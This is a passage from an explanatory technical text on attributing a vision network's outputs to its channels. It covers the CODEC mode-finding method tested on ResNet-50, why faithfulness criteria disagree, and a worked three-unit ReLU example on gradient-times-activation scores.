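People who edit or simplify a network usually want to remove many units at once, and good scores for single units don't guarantee a good choice of group. The CODEC method finds groups by adding up each channel's contributions over the image and training a sparse autoencoder to identify "modes", which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together. For each ImageNet class, Melander and colleagues then picked the mode whose strength best predicted whether an image belonged to that class.

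They tested these choices on ResNet-50 with an ablation test, which removed the mode's most heavily weighted channels, and a preservation test, which kept only those channels in the layer. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes mostly intact. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognize black widows and little else. The method also worked for broader categories. Removing the channels linked to dogs from one of the later layers left the network unable to classify dogs.

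Over all classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary channels better than modes built from activations. The effect of ablation increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks. Melander and colleagues built the modes from the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, which may inflate the results, but the activation modes had the same advantage.

This is good evidence that measuring a unit's effect on the output provides information that its activation doesn't. It is only indirect evidence about gradient-times-activation, because the contributions came from integrated gradients with ten steps, only the positive ones went into the modes, and the autoencoder smoothed them over thousands of images. The test also measured whether the network still picked the right class, so it can't show whether a channel with a score of 6 adds 6 to the logit.

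### Why the tests disagree

Gradient-times-activation did better than conductance when Dhamdhere and colleagues compared both with ablation, but worse when they used each to choose filters for a classifier. Such reversals are common. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight published criteria for judging faithfulness and show that some rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They describe each criterion by the same three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results.

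The eight criteria fall into three families. One, which includes faithfulness correlation, checks whether the scores predict how much the output changes when features are altered. Another checks whether removing the top-scoring features lowers the output. The third checks whether the top-scoring features alone keep the output high, or whether disturbing the other features leaves the output unchanged.

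A network with three units shows how these can conflict. Let

f = max(a, b) + 2c

which a ReLU network can compute without biases as a + ReLU(b − a) + 2c. With a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1, the output is 5:

| Unit | Score | Output with only this unit kept | Fall when only this unit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores add up to 5, so they are complete. They rank a above c, which is correct if we want to know which unit best supports the output on its own. The ranking is wrong if we want to know which unit the output depends on most, because b can replace a but nothing can replace c.

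Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is the true one, because a list of scores has no fixed meaning. The same scores can be used to predict how the output would change, to rank features, or to pick out the few that matter, and each use calls for a different test. On this view, the criteria disagree mostly because they test different claims, not because some of them measure badly. The paper deals with input features, but its argument applies equally to hidden units, since it assumes only a list of scores and a way of altering what they refer to.

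A researcher has to state the claim before choosing the test, because someone who picks the test after seeing the results can make almost any score look good. The setting can also narrow the choice of test. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. The official guidance requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, but it doesn't specify how to select them.

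In a piecewise-linear network, shrinking a single unit by a small fraction always lowers the logit by that fraction of the unit's gradient-times-activation score, except at points exactly where a ReLU switches. In the example above, lowering a by 1% lowers the output by 0.03, which is 1% of 3. Removing a unit entirely lowers the logit by its full score at the last layer, but for pixels the drop can be very different from the score. For the leading filters in Inception, higher scores went with larger effects, but the correlation doesn't show that the effects equaled the scores.

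A score that passes the right test may still not help the person reading it. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) reports that heat maps of important pixels helped users find biases in simple settings but were little help in complex ones.

Work on tense images assumes that the units with negative scores together lower the feature's activation. You can test this with one extra forward pass per image by setting all those units to zero and checking whether the activation rises by about I, the inhibitory total. A much smaller rise would mean that the scores overstate the inhibition. The test can confirm that the inhibition is real, but not that it is cancelling genuine evidence for the feature. For example, the network with the shared unit for a and b passes because removing h_2 raises its output by the full 5 on an image that contains only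 b.
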